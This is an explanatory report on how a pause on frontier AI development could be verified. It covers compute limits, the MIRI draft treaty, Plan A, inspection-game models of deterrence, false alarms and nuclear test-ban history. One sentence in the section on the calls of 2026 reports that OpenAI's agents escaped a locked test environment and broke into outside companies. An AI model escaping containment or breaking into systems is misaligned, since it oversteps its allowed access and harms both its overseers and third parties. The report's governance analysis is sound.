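# Automated monitoring to enforce a pause on frontier AI development

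## What a pause would forbid and what monitors would have to detect

A pause on frontier AI development would be an agreed halt to building AI models more capable than those that already exist. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Under the main proposals, people could keep using existing models during the pause. These proposals start with the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, and neither government is likely to hold back its own companies on the other's word alone. A pause therefore depends on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party is keeping the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise states that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well each state can tell that the others are complying.

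### Training, inference and compute

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training changes the weights to make the model more capable, while inference runs the finished model to produce answers without changing the weights. A pause would forbid training above some size and allow inference. Monitors would have to distinguish the two, which is hard because the same chips do both, often in the same building. Some training also resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and a program scores them before the weights change.

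Compute means the chips used for either activity and the operations they perform. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The H100, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 990 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, a single H100 would take 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), so developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

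Most proposals police compute because it is the easiest input to AI progress to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it and that few companies have much of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity has too many other uses to police instead, and that stored data and algorithms take up too little physical space to find. But a compute limit is only a proxy for safety. Monitors could confirm that a training run stayed under a FLOP limit without anyone knowing whether that limit kept the resulting model safe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to others.

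### Limits, thresholds and enforcement

The treaty limit is the level above which the agreement forbids an activity, such as 10^24 FLOP for a training run. The detection threshold is the smallest violation that monitors can reliably notice. The threshold may be higher than the limit, in which case monitors cannot reliably detect violations that fall between the two. Many verification methods rely on random sampling and approximation, so they may fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise, as Baker and colleagues note. Monitors can lower the threshold by treating weaker signals as suspicious, but this causes more false alarms.

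Baker and colleagues aim to detect only "large-scale" compute use, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, because finer checks would intrude on small computing clusters and eventually on consumer hardware. They add that it may be practical to watch only for hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already close to that scale in early 2025.

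Enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing a violation, which is a separate job from detecting one. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. For AI, Baker and colleagues list options ranging from suspending one's own compliance, through sanctions, to cyber or military attack. Some hardware would do both jobs, since a chip that cannot run a forbidden computation demonstrates compliance and compels it. Where the jobs are separate, detection helps only if it comes within the response window, which runs from the start of a secret violation to the point when a response would be too late.

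### The four-part checking task

Baker and colleagues begin with declarations. Every organization with large amounts of compute would report, confidentially, which clusters it owns and what it runs on them. Monitors would then have to establish four things, which the authors arrived at by adapting a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency:

- Reports of declared uses are accurate. A company might report a month of inference when it had in fact trained a new model.

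- Declared uses obey the rules. A company can honestly report a forbidden training run and hope that nobody notices it breaks the limit.

- Declared data centers run nothing else. An operator might report most of its work truthfully and leave out one large job.

- No hidden data centers exist. Besides secret buildings, this covers unreported clusters inside known data centers, and large numbers of chips that one owner has spread over many sites.

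If all four statements are true, it follows logically that no large violation has taken place. In practice monitors will be more certain of some than of others, and the weakest link decides the result. Suppose they would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only 20% of hidden data centers. A government that knows this and wants to cheat will build a hidden data center, so its chance of getting caught is about 20%, however much everyone has spent on equipment for the declared sites. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

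Baker and colleagues mention exceptions to this reasoning. A hidden site might cost so much that a cheater prefers a riskier but cheaper route. A cheater could also split a prohibited computation between a hidden cluster and a declared one so that each part stays below the detection threshold. They propose adding a buffer by setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the size of the violation that the whole system is supposed to catch.

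### Three families of monitoring

A state can monitor another from outside with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. The advantage of these tools is that they don't require the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six largely independent layers of evidence, but they call its effectiveness unclear, and outsiders would find its results hard to check. Satellite images are only a supplement in their scheme. Such images can help locate a data center, but they reveal little about what it computes.

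Tracking chips and their use requires access, or at least equipment that the host agrees to install. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech version that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. In a more advanced version, the chips themselves would confirm their location remotely. Neither method shows what the chips are computing. To check that, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that record or fingerprint the data entering and leaving computing equipment. Monitors would repeat a random sample of the recorded computations in an isolated facility and see whether the outputs match. This is meant to show, among other things, whether chips that supposedly ran inference were really training.

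The newest monitoring methods use AI systems to read records. A company's weights, training data and code are the most revealing evidence about its work, but also its most valuable property. Baker and colleagues describe small clusters whose security both sides have confirmed, where a lot of information can enter but very little can leave, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Fixed tests could run inside, or a human or an AI agent could examine the material and follow up on anything odd. They note that human examiners pose a greater confidentiality problem because people remember what they have read, whereas the parties could delete an AI examiner after its report. Deletion would help protect the company's secrets, but it doesn't establish whether the AI's judgment is reliable.

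Whistleblower programs and staff interviews fit none of these families, but nearly every plan includes them because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with several layers that back each other up, but they expect that determined cheaters could get around the chip-based layers until research and development make substantial progress. Their evidence is a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis of possible attacks. It supports the claim that workable designs exist on paper, but doesn't establish that the equipment would hold up against a hostile government.

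### A strict design: the MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible treaty based on that view. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and the pause could last for decades.

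The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, take place under monitoring and use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would face none of these requirements. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP, presumably because those models are already capable. These limits are low enough to forbid repeating some training runs whose products were already public in 2025. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues describe their limits as best guesses and defend setting them this low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous.

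To make the limits checkable, the draft would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices) to be in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them (more than 25 gigabits per second in total) or work together on a task over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues wanted a threshold high enough to avoid affecting private individuals and low enough to make an illegally large training run on unmonitored hardware impractically slow.

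Whether it does so depends on the limit. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit on H100 chips running at half their rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when estimating the cost of training.

| Size of training run | What the draft says | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins | 15 days | 6 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 5 months | 2 days |
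| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training new models | 4 years | 23 days |

The cap works well against new models, since few people would spend four years training a model that was unremarkable in 2025. It does much less to prevent further training of existing models, because the owner of a legal 16-chip cluster could exceed the 10^23 limit in about five months with no inspector on site.

The right-hand column raises a harder problem, because a hidden site with 1,000 chips could cross the main limit in a little over three weeks. Even the most modest reading of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, say 2,000 chips running for two months, implies about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the MIRI limit. With 100,000 chips, the total would be more than 250 times the limit. The treaty would therefore forbid activity well below the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their system to catch. They suggest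 that network taps and security features on the chips might also reveal smaller activities, but the power used by small jobs could fall within the margin of error of power meters. Devices on declared chips also don't help to find undeclared chips.

The MIRI draft limits training and also restricts research into more capable general AI, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Monitors would therefore have to watch researchers as well as chips. The draft would not dismantle the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a government that openly abandoned the agreement might then advance its AI quickly, whereas rebuilding a scrapped chip industry could take it a decade or more. They chose the shorter response window so that people could keep using existing AI, and they are counting on strong verification and the political will to act on it.

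### A temporary pause: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different design in July 2026. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, states first declare their compute, then pause new training while monitors check that the chips run only inference, and later resume development with their research open to view. The pause is meant to lead to slower, supervised progress. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post from the team, Larsen (2026) gives January 2030 as the date when scaling resumes in the scenario. By then the parties are confident that they can protect model weights from theft, and Larsen says they could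 stay paused longer if they were not. The plan has no global regulator. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results.

In the same account, the team argues that this is feasible. It says that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. It also says that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

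MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about that last claim. Scher and colleagues think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because even one superintelligence, built anywhere, would be unacceptable. Plan A allows for some hidden chips as long as the declared projects stay ahead. Larsen's best guess is that a tenth of the compute would make the period of rapid AI-driven progress about six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. This argument is reasonable once the declared projects resume, but weaker during the pause, when they are stopped and a covert project gains on them every month. How long the pause can safely last therefore depends on how large a project could stay hidden. Larsen reports that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

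Plan A also shares the MIRI draft's weakness of leaving the chips in place. Larsen cites a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the growing stock of compute "dry tinder" because its owners could quickly use it for the research the agreement had held back if the agreement collapsed. Larsen concedes that a version that limited compute more and algorithms less would be easier to enforce. The team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens.

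### The calls of 2026

For years, proposals for a pause came mostly from people outside the leading AI companies. That changed in 2026, after several alarming disclosures listed in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai stresses that this call was conditional on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together, subject to effective verification. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into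 at least two outside companies.

A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they do not ask for a pause. They argue that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone and that such tools do not yet exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes the letter as a request for the ability to brake if necessary.

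In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress in three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Other major developers backed the call. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

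The November essay instead proposes a speed limit, under which a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This rule would be harder to monitor than a ban on large training runs, because during the wait the company may run the new model for other purposes on the same chips. Chip counts and FLOP totals would not distinguish permitted work from violations, so a person or an automated system would have to see the work itself. Amodei therefore treats the evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's, as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

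## How much detection is enough: results from game theory

Monitors do not have to catch every violation for a pause to hold, but they must catch enough that cheating is not worth the risk. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on "inspection games". In these games, an inspector who cannot check everything faces an inspected party that may gain by breaking the rules and will choose the best time to do so.

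*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who travels without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine if an inspector comes by. Skipping the ticket saves nothing on average once the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60 (figures chosen for illustration), that means checking one passenger in 20.

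The treaty version works the same way. A state that complies gets 0, one that cheats undetected gains d, and one that is caught cheating loses b. A state can expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is higher than d/(b + d). That threshold is one half if the penalty equals the gain, and one quarter if the penalty is three times the gain.

Nobody can fine the United States or China, so the main penalty for breaking an AI pause may be that the other side resumes development too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreements by the gain from defecting first, measured as the increase in the defector's chance of winning the AI race. By this measure, an agreement is more stable if a defector cannot build a large lead before the others react, so detection must be early as well as likely.

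### Detection in time

*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies violations that become more valuable the longer they last. In the simplest case, which Avenhaus summarizes, a thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation. If that is the only inspection, deterrence requires a penalty larger than the gain from a full year of cheating.

Adding one reliable inspection in the middle of the year halves the penalty needed. A cheater can start in January and get caught in June, or wait for the inspectors to leave and run until December, and either way the violation lasts only six months. If the midyear visit catches only half of all violations, the penalty must be three-quarters of a full year's gain, because a cheater who starts in January runs for nine months on average. If the visit is reliable and the cheater cannot tell when it will happen, a lower penalty of about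 37% of a full year's gain is enough.

For some violations, detection is useless after a deadline. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives the example of nuclear safeguards, where the deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn its material into weapon parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency allows seven days for plutonium metal and a year for low-enriched uranium. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) introduced such a deadline to the study of deterrence.

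In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, the inspector divides the year into periods as long as the deadline and inspects a random selection of them. To deter cheating, the share of periods with an inspection must exceed d/(b + d) divided by the chance that an inspection finds a violation, where d is the gain from cheating and b is the penalty for being caught. They illustrate this with a museum where a theft takes 15 minutes, so a 12-hour night has 48 periods. If the penalty is three times the gain and a guard on patrol always notices a theft, the guard needs to make 12 rounds, or about one an hour.

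The same calculation gives a rough idea of how often inspectors would need to visit a data center. With 1,000 H100 chips, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 23 days, so a year has 16 periods of that length. With a penalty again three times the gain, four surprise visits a year would be enough if each were certain to expose a forbidden run, and eight would be enough if each had a 50% chance. This is a modest burden, but the calculation covers only sites the inspectors know about.

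### Gan's model of a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to frontier AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume development, which Gan calls a breakout. Each country faces four possible outcomes:

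| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country's payoff from a mutual pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

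Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

Monitoring changes the result by making a breakout a gamble. Suppose that during a breakout, monitors make an average of m findings per month, and that the response window is w months. The chance of at least one finding in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely finding, the other country resumes development, since racing pays it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A country will comply if the gamble is worth no more than the pause:

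3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, monitors need to average only one finding every 31 months (0.032 per month), which gives them about a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. The treaty formula gives the same answer, because a successful breakout gains 0.7 over the pause and a failed one loses 1.5, and 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) is 32%.

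This threshold is much lower than one might expect, but monitoring must meet it even for the violations that are hardest to detect. Monitors who would catch only 20% of hidden data centers fall short, however well they watch the declared ones. Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. Racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's model even with good monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

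### Deterrence and assurance

At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence works in the model only because a government that weighs its options correctly doesn't attempt a breakout. If a real government valued a lead more than Gan assumes, or misjudged its chances, the monitors would probably fail to stop it. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) describes a scale US intelligence had in 1979 for its confidence in detecting a violation. On that scale, a 10% to 50% chance of detection counted as "low" confidence, and "high" began at 90%.

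Assurance, meaning being fairly sure that a breakout would fail, requires much more detection than deterrence does. To hold the chance of success to 10%, mw must be at least 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), six times the minimum for deterrence. With a 12-month window, this comes to 0.19 findings per month.

The countries in Gan's example would not agree to that. Monitoring at a rate of m findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither would accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. Even at that rate, which would use up their entire gain from the pause, a breakout would still succeed about half the time.

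Whether deterrence is enough depends on what the pause is for. MIRI's position calls for assurance, while Plan A, which tolerates some hidden chips, could more easily rely on deterrence. Even then, governments would want some margin for error, because they can't be sure how their rivals weigh the outcomes. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) discusses this uncertainty and mentions one rough approach, maximizing "excess deterrence". In Gan's example, the available margin is the range between 0.032 and 0.056 findings per month, and it shrinks as the pause goes on.

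### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81% of the follower's initial progress, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The leader therefore has those 12 months to respond, since Gan treats a response as too late once the follower overtakes.

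During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, which grows with the square root of compute, doubles every year. A secret project that starts later therefore begins with the same AI but more hardware, and catches up sooner. The monitors must then find it sooner, which costs more:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
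|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The countries will keep cooperating only if the last column stays at or above 1.0, the payoff from racing. It falls to 1.0 after 18.9 months, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost each country more than the pause is worth.

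The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only its lead would not notice that a breakout takes less time later in the pause. A fixed deadline for detection can therefore become too long. If the treaty requires monitors to find any breakout within a year, that is soon enough on the first day of the pause, but a breakout that starts in month 12 succeeds after 8.61 months. Monitors who found it after ten months would meet the deadline and still be too late.

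The date when cooperation fails depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause remains worthwhile through month 31.8. By then, too little of the example's planned 36-month pause is left for a cheater to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would not agree to pause at all. Cheaper detection equipment could therefore determine whether countries reach an agreement and how long it lasts.

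Delay also makes cooperation fail sooner. If the leader needs one month to restart its program after a finding, cooperation fails after 14.8 months, and if it needs two, cooperation fails after 10.9. These delays include only the restart, and governments would probably spend additional time arguing about what the finding meant.

Faster chip growth has a similar effect. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation again fails after 10.9 months. In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a treaty that also froze the number of chips would keep the window at 12 months. These results quantify Davidson's "dry tinder" criticism of Plan A, because a growing stock of chips makes the agreement harder to police well before anyone breaks it.

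More evenly matched countries have less time to detect cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, the two countries would never agree to pause, though they might at half the cost. If they are equal in capability and compute, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately, so a pause can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation lasts 12.4 months if winning takes a 12-month lead, but never starts if six months is enough.

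The treaty can also make cooperation more valuable by requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research. If monitors verify this too, the chance of catastrophe during the pause falls, and Gan estimates that cooperation would last 25.5 months instead of 18.9. That is still far shorter than the longest stop in Plan A, which Gan says would last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

### False alarms

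Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both sides accept it. Real monitors would make mistakes, and because most sites would be innocent, even a small error rate could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose monitors check 1,000 data centers, one of which is breaking the treaty. Their system flags 90% of violators and 1% of innocent sites. On average it will flag 0.9 violators and about 10 innocent sites, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If the monitors check every site monthly, they will have to resolve about 10 false alarms each month.

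O'Neill explains this result by separating the strength of the evidence from what the observer believed before seeing it. In this example, an alarm is 90 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one, which is strong evidence, but the initial odds were 999 to 1 against guilt. An official who initially believed that one site in 50 was guilty would conclude from the same alarm that the site had about a 65% chance of being guilty. Two governments can therefore read the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to act on it.

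A second check at each flagged site would help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first's, about 89% of the sites that fail both checks will be violating the pause. However, the monitors will then catch only 81% of violators, and will take longer to do so. The second check adds much less if both tend to make the same error, such as flagging an unusual but legal workload as training.

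A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate because, as O'Neill points out, a system could detect every violation by declaring one every time. O'Neill also shows that better verification can make an alarm less believable, because a rival that knows about the improvement is less likely to cheat. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and then receives evidence that is 90 times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not. The government should now be 91% sure. If better equipment makes the evidence twice as strong but also reduces the initial chance of cheating to 0.1%, the government should be only 15% sure after an alarm. O'Neill sees this lower confidence as a sign that deterrence is working. But it could also make governments slow to respond to a real breakout, and Gan's calculation depends on a prompt response.

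False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because a country gains less from complying if it may be accused anyway. In Avenhaus's version of the game with false alarms, monitors need a higher detection rate to compensate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a false alarm ends the pause and restarts the race over the response window. With Gan's payoffs, the chance of an alarm during a real breakout must then rise from 32% to about 45%. The expected gain from the pause falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the countries would be willing to spend a fifth less on monitoring.

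False alarms also give inspectors a reason to skip checks. If inspectors can decide each time whether to check, and they expect the other side to comply, they would rather not risk a false accusation. Once they skip checks, the other side has an incentive to cheat again. In a related result, *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) finds that the better verification technology is, the less often governments use it. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid the problem of skipped checks by committing in advance to check every time, at an announced false alarm rate. This is a reason for an AI pause treaty to specify the inspection schedule and the criteria for an alarm, so that neither depends on how much the parties trust each other in a given year.

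### How much the numbers depend on assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. Small changes in the inputs greatly change how long cooperation lasts. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from the pause, and cooperation fails after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. At 60%, it fails after 2.9 months. Gan also fixes the time needed to catch a cheating leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks as well, cooperation may last only 12.4 months.

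Cooperation can fail whether the assumed danger of a race is high or low. The payoffs in the main example assume a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses elsewhere in the model assumes 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation fails almost immediately.

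At least one of Gan's assumptions may make a pause look more fragile than it is. Gan treats a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI. But in the same simulation, a leader that never noticed the breakout and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because its research is much faster. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because the follower could use it to gain a military advantage.

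The 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast for any real treaty. The underlying condition is more robust because it doesn't depend on particular values. Each side must lose no more from the monitoring needed to deter a breakout than it gains from the pause. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, and leaves out what a state loses by letting a rival look inside its data centers. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider that loss the main reason that arms control is rare. If it were as large as the loss of resources, the total loss from monitoring would double, and in Gan's example neither country would agree to pause.

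## Nuclear test bans: detection limits, disputed signals and inspection quotas

Game theory can estimate how much detection a pause would need, but not how much monitors can achieve. Nuclear test bans provide the longest record of monitoring a forbidden activity from a distance. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force. Most arguments about verification have concerned underground tests, because earthquakes and mining blasts can resemble them.

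### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that seismometers can record thousands of kilometers away. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988), a study for the US Congress, divides monitoring into detection (noticing and locating an event) and identification (deciding whether it was a nuclear explosion). Detection is easier. In July 1985, instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the background noise.

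Seismologists can rule out most seismic events as nuclear tests from their location and depth. In the Soviet Union, more than 90% were either too deep or in an implausible place. Seismologists classify the rest by the waves they produce. An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock equally in all directions, which mainly produces compressional waves (P-waves). In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, which produces strong shear waves (S-waves). *Waveform data processing and analysis*, from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty, compares North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, with a 2002 earthquake in the same region. A South Korean station recorded large P-waves and much smaller S-waves from the test, while the earthquake had produced the opposite pattern.

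These methods become less reliable as events get smaller. A weak event reaches few stations, so its depth and location are uncertain, and noise may hide some of the waves that analysts need to compare. There are also more candidates to rule out, since earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each step down in magnitude. (Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which one unit means waves ten times as large. A one-kiloton explosion in solid contact with rock measures roughly 4 to 4.5.)

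Mining blasts are even harder to tell from nuclear tests because they are also explosions. Mines usually fire their charges about 0.2 seconds apart, which can leave a recognizable pattern, but an event without that pattern could still be a mining blast. Industrial explosions of one to ten kilotons happened less than once a year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, so this problem mainly affects the search for very small or muffled tests.

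### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts. They designed a control system with about 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to work for explosions as small as about five kilotons if inspectors could visit the sites of events the instruments could not identify. Within months, data from new American tests showed that underground explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. A five-kiloton test therefore resembled smaller earthquakes, which are more common, so inspectors might need to visit many more sites.

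The two governments bargained over the number of inspections for the next few years. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, against an American proposal of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In a letter of December 19, 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted inspections again, but no more than two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The United States lowered its proposal to seven in February 1963.

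In April, the American and British ambassadors proposed a different formula. A newspaper report from the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a total of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Unlike a fixed yearly quota, this would have let inspectors save visits for a suspicious year and prevented a cheater from waiting until they had used up the year's allowance.

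Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the quotas of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official record of US diplomacy, notes that the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed.

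A rough calculation suggests that the quality of leads about where to inspect mattered more than the difference between the two offers. If the instruments left 100 Soviet events unidentified each year, inspectors choosing at random would visit 3% of them with three inspections and 7% with seven. Both are far below the 25% chance of detection that deters cheating when the penalty is three times the gain. If satellite pictures and other intelligence could narrow the 100 events to a dozen, three inspections would reach 25%, provided that an inspection always found the evidence.

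The negotiators never agreed on the number of inspections. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans, which would not require them. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the obstacle, and the two sides reached agreement on July 25 after 12 days of talks. Both superpowers then kept developing new warheads through underground tests. The treaty was easy to verify because it covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

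### Muffled explosions

A cheater could also try to weaken the signal. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, proposed setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks its surroundings, which makes strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over such a wide area of wall that the rock only flexes and springs back. Latter's theory predicted that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300.

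The United States tested the idea in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 the Salmon test, a tightly packed explosion of 5.3 kilotons, left a cavity about 17 meters in radius. Two years later, the Sterling test set off 0.38 kilotons inside that cavity. The signal was about 70 times smaller than that of a tightly packed explosion of the same size, a much weaker effect than the theoretical maximum. The reduction also depends on the frequency of the waves. The Office of Technology Assessment put it at only seven to ten times at high frequencies, which is one reason seismologists wanted stations close enough to record high-frequency waves.

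The reduction also depends on the surrounding material. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 National Academies report that gives a reduction factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock, compared with 70 for salt. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports a factor of about five to ten for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

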